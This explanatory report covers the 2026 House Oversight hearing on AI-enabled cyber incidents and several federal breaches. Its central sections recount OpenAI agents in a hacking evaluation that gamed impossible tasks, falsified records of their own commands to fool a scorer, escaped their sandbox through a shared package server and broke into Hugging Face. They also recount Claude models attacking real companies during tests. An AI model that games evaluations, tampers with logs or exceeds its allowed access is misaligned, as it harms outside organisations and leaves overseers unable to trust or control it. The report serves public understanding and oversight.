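# The Cyber Incidents and Technology Outages of 2026 and the House Oversight Testimony on AI Risk

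## The hearing, the testimony and its four cases

On 2 December 2026, two subcommittees of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, one of the main investigative committees of the US Congress, held a joint hearing on computer attacks and failures in the age of artificial intelligence. The committee's official notice, *Defend, Detect, Disclose: Responding to AI-Enabled Cyber Incidents* (2026), lists one subcommittee that covers cybersecurity, government technology and innovation, and another that covers the economy, energy and regulation. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, leads the first. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, chairs the second, and his opening remarks appear in Targeted News Service's *Burlison Opens Hearing on Detecting and Preventing AI-Enabled Cyber Incidents* (2026).

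Congress had been discussing the subject for weeks. On 17 November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the director of national intelligence that AI was making software weaknesses easier to find and exploit, and that the country's defences were falling behind. The next day, House members questioned homeland security and intelligence officials about a series of failures at large companies and public bodies. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four financial regulators defended their own security before another House committee on 1 December, after a breach of a Treasury system.

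Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, describes the 2 December hearing as a response to a series of hacks over the previous six months by frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. So the members had at least three kinds of problem to consider: AI systems that broke into computers during tests, people who used AI to carry out attacks, and services that stopped working. Much of the public discussion that autumn did not distinguish between them.

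### The witnesses and their employers

Press accounts name four witnesses. All four work for organisations with a stake in what Congress does next, though the stakes differ.

Sam Rubin is senior vice president of consulting and threat intelligence at Unit 42, the part of the security company Palo Alto Networks that investigates attacks. He told the members that defenders face too much data, moving too fast, for people to handle alone, and that security teams should use AI to find and stop intruders. Palo Alto Networks sells that kind of help. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who used autonomous AI agents to breach a company's network within hours, and Palo Alto Networks listed two of its own services at the top of the account. This commercial interest is a reason to separate what the investigators found from what they recommend buying,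 but not to disbelieve their findings, since they often see evidence that nobody outside the victim's network sees.

Neil Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, and was once chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Chilson expresses optimism about AI and wants to rely mostly on existing law, especially the FTC's powers. Morgan Plummer is vice president of policy design and delivery at Americans for Responsible Innovation, also a nonprofit, and asked for mandatory safeguards on the companies that build frontier models. Their disagreement over new rules is partly about what went wrong, so the facts of each case matter.

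The fourth witness, Nick Leiserson, is president of the Center for Advancing Cybersecurity at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which is also a nonprofit. IST describes its purpose as bringing technologists, policymakers and industry leaders together on security problems. The centre runs a task force on ransomware (attacks that lock up a victim's data for money), a coalition for the defence of schools, and a project on "cyber-poor" operators, its term for organisations that people's safety depends on but that have little to spend on security. IST has no product to sell, but it has a programme to advance, and Leiserson's testimony is close to it. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Leiserson said the government "needs to stand in" for the many organisations without the resources to respond to threats.

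### Leiserson's testimony

The written testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership: Meeting the New Era of AI-Enabled Cyber Risk*, is urgent in tone. Leiserson (2026) wrote that "Congressional leadership to shore up our institutions" is needed more than at any other time in Leiserson's career in the field, and ended the passage with a reference to a "coming storm". According to IST's summary, Leiserson used three recent cyber incidents and one recent technology outage to illustrate the challenges facing cybersecurity.

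IST does not name the four cases in that summary, and no press account of the hearing establishes which they were or what lesson Leiserson took from each. The following sections therefore examine documented events of each kind, but including an event does not mean that Leiserson cited it.

The testimony's four cases are three attacks and an outage. Since an outage needs no attacker, the selection suggests that Leiserson was concerned with how well institutions cope with computer failures of any cause, not only with hostile use of AI. Others in Washington were reasoning the same way. Two weeks earlier, Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, had suggested that worry about a flood of AI-discovered flaws might have overshadowed the more basic need to withstand technical problems of every sort (Starks,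 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*).

According to White, Leiserson warned in spoken evidence that gaps in the current reporting requirements could keep regulators from seeing threats across the private sector. The proposed remedy was the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which requires certain organisations to report attacks to CISA. Until the government puts the act into effect, Leiserson said, news of an incident might travel "in some soda straw way". The phrase suggests that each official would see only a small part of what was happening, and nobody would notice that the same intruder had attacked, say, five companies in five industries.

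James Comer, the chairman of the full committee, put out a release on the hearing the next day. Targeted News Service reproduced its headline, "Federal Government Must Adapt to Evolving AI-Enabled Cyber Incidents".

### Incidents, outages, flaws and agents

Several words in that headline and in the testimony need fixed meanings, because the press and the witnesses use them loosely.

A cyber incident is an event in which someone or something gains unauthorised access to a computer system, or disrupts or damages it. A technology outage is the failure of a computer service, whatever the cause. Ransomware that shuts down a hospital's records is both. A thief who quietly copies the records causes only an incident, while a faulty update that freezes them causes only an outage. For hours or days, a patient or traveller sees no difference between an outage caused by ransomware and one caused by a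 faulty update.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. After someone finds a vulnerability and reports it to the software's maker, the maker writes and releases a patch. Every organisation that runs the software then has to test the patch on its own systems and install it, usually while those systems are in use. An organisation's systems remain vulnerable until it installs the patch, and the release can itself alert attackers to the flaw, because they compare the old code with the new to see what changed.

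AI speeds up the first of these steps far more reliably than the last. Cantwell and Rounds write that testing and installing patches across connected systems takes "weeks or months" and risks disrupting essential services, in a letter quoted by Greig and Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, adds that many businesses run old systems that were not designed for present-day threats and are hard to upgrade. These businesses can be harmed both by leaving a flaw unfixed and by fixing it in a hurry.

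An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as running commands, to complete a task. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, similarly describes agents in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) as systems that go beyond creating content, carry out complex tasks autonomously and make decisions as conditions change. Unlike a chatbot, which can write attack code but needs a person to run it, an agent can run the code, read the error message and try something else. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that they try to cut off from other systems.

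An AI-enabled incident is a cyber incident in which AI helped find the flaw, write the code or run the attack. The term applies whether AI's part was large or small.

### Four questions for every case

Judging any of these events requires answering four questions, each less simple than it looks: what happened, what AI did, who detected the problem and how quickly, and whom the people in charge told and when.

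It is often unclear in the first days what happened, so the exact wording of early official statements matters. *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* (CBS News, 2026) quotes what federal officials had found by 18 November about that month's outages. Their finding covers only coordinated attacks and only the evidence seen by that date, so it does not rule out an uncoordinated attack or later evidence of a coordinated one. *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a stronger claim from the same hearing, where the officials tied the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching. This is better evidence than a lack of suspicious signs because engineers can check a specific cause against their records.

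AI's role in an attack has to be assessed stage by stage. Two examples that GAO summarises from industry reports show how much the label "AI-enabled" can cover. In February 2026 a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread campaign, and got into devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity at login. AI helped an unskilled person reach many devices, but an ordinary precaution would have prevented the break-ins. In June 2026 investigators uncovered a laboratory for malware (malicious software). Attackers had set several AI agents to search security research for new techniques, sort them by established frameworks, try them against different security products in test environments, and report the results. AI did this skilled work before any victim was involved, so a company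 attacked with the finished malware might have found no trace of AI in its own network.

*Who detected it, and how fast*, covers both the time from the intruder's entry to detection and the time from detection to the intruder's removal. A victim that says it "contained the attack within an hour" may be counting only the second. The attack that Cruz and colleagues investigated took hours from start to breach, so a team that reviews its alerts every morning may notice an intruder that quick only after the damage is done. Who noticed also matters, because learning of a break-in from its own monitoring shows that an organisation's defences work at least in part, while hearing of it from a customer, a journalist or the company whose AI model did the breaking in shows that they don't, however fast the organisation moved afterwards.

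The question of *whom they told, and when* usually has several answers. The victim may inform a regulator, the police, the people whose data the intruder took, investors and the public, each on a different day and under a different rule. Incident reporting, which means telling others that an attack or failure happened, is different from vulnerability disclosure, which means telling a software maker or the public about a flaw. A company can publish a flaw promptly but say nothing for months about who used it against whom. Leiserson's complaint about the soda straw concerns incident reports.

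### Four roles for AI

The answers to the second question fall into four groups, and the group decides which remedy makes sense.

In some cases AI attacks without being asked. A developer gives an agent a task, and the agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter. Johnson notes that in many of the reported cases no human requested or suggested any hacking, which makes it hard to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, because criminal liability there depends on intent. People can still be responsible for an attack they did not ask for. Chilson told the members that such incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people built the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, made a compatible point from the other side of the aisle, saying that companies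 cannot use the strength of their models as an excuse if they leave gaps in their own systems. Both can be right even when the agent's actions surprise everyone who set it running.

In other cases, a human attacker used AI as a tool. These include the February and June attacks in GAO's summary and the breach that Unit 42 investigated. Even when agents carried out most of the steps, a person chose to attack, so the intent is clearer than in cases where AI acted without being asked. The remaining questions are how much the AI contributed and whether its maker could have noticed the misuse.

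AI can also contribute to an outage without an attack. A model finds a vulnerability, the software's maker issues a patch, and the rush to install it interrupts a service. This is plausible, but showing that it happened in a given outage requires evidence that a patch caused the outage, that the patch fixed a security flaw, and that AI found the flaw. Officials who attribute an outage to "maintenance and patching" have addressed at most the first of these points. Much maintenance is unrelated to security, and people were finding flaws, and breaking things while fixing them, long before AI.

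The remaining cases fall under "no role shown." Starks reports that after the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights in November, Andersen said no cyberattack was tied to the stoppage. Without evidence of some other AI involvement, the event belongs in this group. So does any breach whose only link to AI is that news coverage mentions them together. Bracken's headline pairs escalating AI attacks with a story about regulators and a compromised Treasury system, and *US cyber resilience, oversight tested in series of attacks* (Jones, 2026) covers attacks on industrial sites alongside the unforced errors of AI companies. These pairings are fair journalism, but they aren't evidence that AI played a part in the breach or the attacks on the plants. The category reflects the published evidence, so a case can leave it when investigators release more.

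## The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for an attack. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill inside a sandbox, and their attempts to cheat on it led to the break-in.

The evidence comes mostly from three accounts, each with a weakness. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August logs events to the minute, but OpenAI is the company that lost control of the agents. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day, having worked with another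 research group, Redwood Research. The investigators read the agents' own written reasoning, but only for the dates and questions agreed with OpenAI.

### A hacking test with one way out

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can attack a piece of software through a particular vulnerability. If the attack works, the agent can read a secret string called a flag and submit it as proof. According to the instructions, an agent would fail if it got in by any other route.

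OpenAI ran the test without its classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests in its commercial products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The models were also less inclined than usual to refuse such requests, according to OpenAI (2026) in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. Safety therefore depended on the test's isolation.

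Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents. Because the agents needed ordinary software packages to work, OpenAI let them connect to one internal server, which downloaded packages from the internet and kept copies. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory software. Many agents logged in to it with the same credentials, and it did not hide one user's activity from another.

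According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

### Warnings before the break-in

The trouble started in training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package server, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed at about that time, but OpenAI's report describes no action in response.

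On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server and created accounts for themselves. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

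It continued until the agents' own traffic knocked the server out late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage the next day found an unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline. They built a replacement, removed the shared credentials from new work, blocked the flaw they had found and reported it to JFrog on 6 July. Testing resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not then know about the message board, or did not see its significance. But the people who answered the 27 June alert had identified the board. The company had the information it needed but restarted the test without using it.

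### From the message board to the attack

The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents reached a public website at six minutes past midnight, according to OpenAI's log. They had found another way through the rebuilt server, and over the following days they exploited vulnerabilities in it that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about.

The message board returned on 8 July. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, because the vulnerability it had to use could not reveal the flag. It noticed traces of other agents on the server and left a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

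Faulty test questions explain much of this, because agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for help. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal evaluations, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents took four hours to find a cheat that worked on every task. They could then calculate any flag without attacking anything. They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.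 As METR understands it, an agent could have earned a perfect score just by submitting the calculated flag.

Instead, the agents tried to fool the scorer they expected. One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the test's target programs with easier ones, and others worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. Agents with little budget left agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. METR thinks that together the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

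The agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier test runs, and so clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose some of its secrets. Shortly after 16:00 UTC, another agent began running commands on the company's systems. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join.

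Agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines within 13 hours of running their first commands. They copied four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for the company's databases, internal network and staff messaging system. They also used accounts belonging to users of other services, and a test environment that a customer had rented from the cloud computing company Modal. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

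At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, before anyone had intervened, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every important coordinator that METR identified. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. The remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code almost a day later, at 00:50 UTC on 13 July, according to OpenAI's log. Hugging Face locked them out that day.

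### How METR reached its numbers

METR reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's report gave no number of agents, but the company said METR's figure was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching its ExploitGym runs of 7 to 13 July for the board's location on the server. The search returned 1,196 runs, which matches the figure of about 1,200. The internal model produced 1,074 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122.

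The investigators tested whether the collection was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the run that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Agents had cut many files into fragments to post them, so the board's 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

The figure of 700 depends more on judgement, because it requires deciding what counts as taking part. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and three people could not read them all. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading and checked what it could by hand. This was an awkward choice because some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and says it cannot rule out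 deliberate deception.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, objected to this and to the terms of the investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators could not question the main model, and their mandate did not cover how its behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR took no payment beyond about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, and states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The objections are strongest on the topics METR left out and weaker on the count of agents on the board, which comes from a simple search of the records.

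### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first public statement said that the models had been trying "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". METR concluded that the models' main aim, as it appears in their written reasoning, was to learn how the scorer worked. That reasoning may not capture everything that drove their behavior.

METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better. The agents could already calculate their flags two days before they broke into Hugging Face, and many had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Stealing answers would have gained them little, but information about the scorer might have let them use the answers they had.

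The difference affects how far investigators can trust the records, because an agent trying to pass inspection has a reason to alter the evidence, whereas one trying to find an answer can stop once it has one. In at least 96 of METR's transcripts, an agent disguised actions by making the record show one command while the system ran another. All the examples METR found were small trials, though more thorough tampering would have been harder to spot. The agents' reasoning in these examples was about the automated scorer and did not mention deceiving people.

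The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because the research seemed useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them took part. A transcript excerpt quoted in the LessWrong discussion shows one agent refusing because it considered the activity malicious.

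### The attack on OpenAI's own computers

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, while ExploitGym was still running, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attackers had reached any of its data.

On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's research computers. In one run, they used a publicly known operating system flaw to escape their sandbox to the host machine, then moved to other machines. In a separate run, agents driven by a different internal model, which had played no part in the original attack, regained administrator rights using keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server. The keys and code had remained there after the July attackers were cut off.

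Agents read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for the security tool OpenAI used to monitor its own systems. They also set up connections that could have exposed part of the research network to the internet. The monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 17:34, an agent captured a flag by the intended method, and responders began stopping the test three minutes later.

OpenAI says that these events played no part in the Hugging Face break-in and that neither affected its products or its customers' data. METR's remit ended on 13 July, so the account of 19 July comes only from OpenAI.

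### Who noticed, and who told whom

The intervals between each event and its detection vary from less than a day to almost two weeks.

| Event | Began | Who noticed, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages during training | 12 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | No recorded action |
| Agents take over the package server | 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged related activity on 27 June; staff found the takeover on 5 July, after an outage | Run continued until the outage; server rebuilt |
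| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Agents locked out |
| Same break-in, as seen from OpenAI | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | Test blocked; models later shut down |
| Agents attack OpenAI's research computers | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool, the same day | Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert |

Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion, though the company's first notice does not give the hour. The agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days, according to the extract from the company's later technical timeline in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The weekend may have slowed the company's response. One of the improvements it announced was an alarm that reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week".

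For a week after that, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's ignorance among the main findings. OpenAI's staff discovered the connection on 20 July while investigating the previous day's alert, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials, two of which it had already replaced after the attack. The name of OpenAI's package server also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.

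OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the attack "a significant security incident". By then, Hugging Face had told the public and reported the attack to law enforcement agencies, which it did not name. Neither company's account mentions any other report to a government body, by OpenAI or by Hugging Face.

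Some of the most important facts took longer to come out. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said that its own security team had discovered the activity. It left out the alert of 27 June, the server takeover and the decision to restart, so a reader who relied on the statement would have thought that the agents had broken out without warning. A week later, OpenAI disclosed that agents had also used four accounts at four other services. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, it revealed that agents had been using message boards since May. The full chronology came with the report of 26 August.

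### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI and Hugging Face's later timeline both attribute the attack to OpenAI's models. METR identifies the vast majority of the agents, and perhaps all of them, as instances of the two OpenAI models, though it cannot rule out a small contribution from others. The first-hand accounts do not support Johnson's claim, on the news site CyberScoop, that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked Hugging Face.

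Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported break-ins at other organisations. OpenAI's announcement had prompted it to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude entered the systems of real, unnamed organisations. The two it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. That does not fit Hugging Face, which had detected an attack and announced it two weeks earlier. Johnson's sentence probably merges the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures.

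All three of Anthropic's cases came from exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a flag. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but the test environment did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the environment.

In four runs an older model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in every run that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One system belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to go further. It had noted early on that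 this would be wrong on the real internet, but reasoned that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so at least one went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, halted its cybersecurity tests the same day and identified the incidents the next day. It contacted the victims on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

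Johnson also attributes hacks to models from Google and Meta, but gives no details. News reports offer better evidence that the problem is widespread. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, though these may not all be break-ins. SecurityWeek reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found Anthropic and OpenAI models acting against real people, organisations and open-source projects.

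### Were the agents too capable to contain?

After 5 July, agents got back onto the internet within hours of the test restarting, even though OpenAI had found a break-in, rebuilt the affected server and blocked the route the agents had used. They found vulnerabilities that the software's maker did not know about. OpenAI argues in its report that organisations can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that it will be limited by how much a few people can attend to at once. About 700 agents shared discoveries over a weekend, which is good evidence for this claim.

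Containing an agent can mean building a sandbox that it cannot leave, or noticing that it has left and switching it off. The agents repeatedly escaped the sandbox, but no account describes them resisting a shutdown. The attack on OpenAI's computers ended when responders stopped the runs on 19 July, which staff could have done on 27 June.

At the House hearing, Neil Chilson traced the incident to a series of human decisions, and OpenAI's own report confirms each of them. The sandboxes shared a server that could reach the internet, and many agents shared one set of credentials for it by design. At least some of the agents' objectives were impossible to meet honestly. Staff saw the agents breaking out and let them carry on. Not all of the decisions were OpenAI's, however, since Hugging Face's own users had left exposed some of the credentials that the agents used against it.

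Anthropic's cases support the same conclusion even more clearly, because Claude needed no great capability to get in. It used weak passwords and other well-known methods, over an internet connection that should not have been there. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, commenting on both disclosures in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, called the Hugging Face break-in more a story about containment than about an attacker. Sophos sells security products, but the record supports his reading.

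Chilson says less about why the agents tried to get out at all, and some models tried more readily than others. Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. OpenAI reviewed its internal model's training and found that attempts to cheat and to probe systems outside the task had become more common as training went on. The training process had sometimes rewarded these attempts when they succeeded. People also chose that process, though not this result, and a better sandbox would not have changed what the model had learned.

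### The safeguards that were off

Both companies had lowered their safeguards for the tests. Johnson reports that Chilson, METR and others think this partly caused the agents' hacks. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the instructions and software surrounding its commercial products could reduce models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI obtained them itself after it knew what to look for. METR's remit did not include judging the classifiers, but it thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

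Measuring how well a model can hack requires turning off some safeguards, such as classifiers that block every hacking attempt. Monitoring can stay on, because watching an agent does not stop it from performing. OpenAI had systems to check its models' written reasoning, but used them mainly on its internal coding agents and much less on research of this kind. It now says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic admits that watching its test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

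State officials' case against OpenAI centres on a lack of safeguards. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states alleges the model operated without adequate safeguards or oversight. It also says that OpenAI "released" the model in July, which is misleading, since the main model was for internal research and only a small number of employees used it. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) goes further and alleges a "complete lack of oversight". OpenAI did have monitoring, which produced alerts, but people mishandled them.

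California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had also opened an investigation by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Bonta had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring the previous year under an agreement that committed the company to security measures, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" and was watching whether the wider AI industry complied with state law.

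OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The scale of the attack and the choice of Hugging Face as a target would have been hard to predict, but an escape of some kind was foreseeable, because by the time OpenAI restarted the test on 7 July, its staff had seen agents reach the internet, exchange messages and take over the server that connected them.

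## Breaches of government systems

House members raised the Treasury breach with financial regulators on 1 December. The public record of the breach consists mainly of a short notice on a government website and a few answers from a spokesperson. By contrast, OpenAI eventually published a log of its agents' attack that was accurate to the minute.

The victim was the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that gathers intelligence on money laundering and other financial crime. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks, credit unions, brokerages and casinos must report large cash transactions and customer behaviour that looks suspicious to FinCEN. The suspicious activity reports are especially sensitive because they can name people who have not been charged with a crime.

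### What FinCEN disclosed

On the evening of Tuesday 24 November, FinCEN disclosed "unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems" in a banner on the website where institutions file reports, and said it had taken some systems offline as a precaution. The bureau did not say which systems the intruder entered, how, for how long, who the intruder was, or whether anyone took or altered data (Otto, 2026, *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*).

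The banner appeared on the filing website, but FinCEN did not say that the intruder had broken into that site. The site kept working, though the bureau warned that some services might be unavailable. Otto places the site at the centre of the disruption, but this describes where banks felt the effects and does not establish where the intruder got in.

The next day, a spokesperson said that the FBI and CISA were helping with the investigation, according to Greig (2026) in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*. Investigators had no evidence of a breach of the Bank Secrecy Act database or the database that records who really owns and controls companies. This finding was very early and covered only those two databases, but if it holds, the intruder missed the two collections that a money launderer or a foreign intelligence service would most want. DiMolfetta (2026),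 in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*, notes that FinCEN had still not disclosed what information the attackers might have reached.

Suspicious activity reports support criminal, tax and national security investigations, so late filings caused by the disruption could delay information that investigators need. FinCEN kept a telephone hotline open for urgent cases and gave affected institutions more time to file. *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the new deadline as 30 December.

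No group has claimed the attack. Greig notes that Chinese state-backed groups were accused of breaching the Treasury in 2024 and 2025. In the first breach, hackers reached computers used by then Treasury secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy. US prosecutors later charged twelve Chinese nationals, including two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. This history makes China an obvious suspect, but it is not evidence of who carried out the 2026 attack.

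### Three other federal breaches

FinCEN's notice came at the end of a bad fortnight for federal agencies. On the same Tuesday, The New York Times reported a breach at the CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies: the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence services. The Straits Times carries the full article as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026).

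The intruder entered a system that searches public and commercial material for intelligence. People familiar with the matter said the breach exposed some unclassified information but put no classified material at risk, and one of them said the agencies had resolved the problem. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes a source as saying that "no other systems are currently at risk."

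A breach of an unclassified system can still do harm. The Straits Times notes that data bought from commercial vendors can be highly revealing, especially when combined with other data. An intruder might also be able to infer from such a system which subjects the analysts were studying, though no official has said this happened.

The FBI was investigating a breach of its National Crime Information Center, which CNN had reported. Police across the country use this database to look up wanted people, missing persons and stolen property. President Trump appeared to confirm the hack in a telephone interview with Fox News on 21 November, saying "it's not good". *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump suggested the breach could reveal information about investigations he had criticised. Tampering could do as much harm as theft, because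 police at a roadside stop act on what the database shows.

According to a Department of Agriculture employee, the department discovered an incident in the same week, and some of its internal applications went offline.

On 22 November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and acting national cyber director, tried to calm the public by saying that such incidents had long been part of American life and that the FBI was handling its own "in the ordinary course". Two days later the press reported that Clayton's own office was among the victims of the intelligence breach. Clayton was right that breaches are common, but their frequency has no bearing on how serious any one of them is. Greig lists the departments of Defense, Transportation and Justice and the federal bankruptcy courts among the year's other victims.

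### From entry to public notice

| Breach | Entry | Detection | Containment | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | Not disclosed | By 24 November | Some systems offline by 24 November | FinCEN's notice, 24 November |
| Intelligence agencies' system | Not disclosed | "Recently", as of 24 November | Resolved by 24 November, according to one unnamed person | The New York Times, 24 November |
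| FBI crime database | Not disclosed | By 21 November | Not disclosed | CNN, by 21 November |
| Department of Agriculture | Not disclosed | Week of 16 November | Some applications offline | Nextgov, by 24 November |

Nobody outside the government can calculate how long any of these intruders went unnoticed, which would be the best measure of how well the agencies monitor their systems. FinCEN took a step towards containment by taking systems offline, but it did not say that it had removed the intruder. The public record contains only enough information to calculate intervals after detection. The House hearing took place seven days after FinCEN's notice, and the new filing deadline fell 36 days after the notice.

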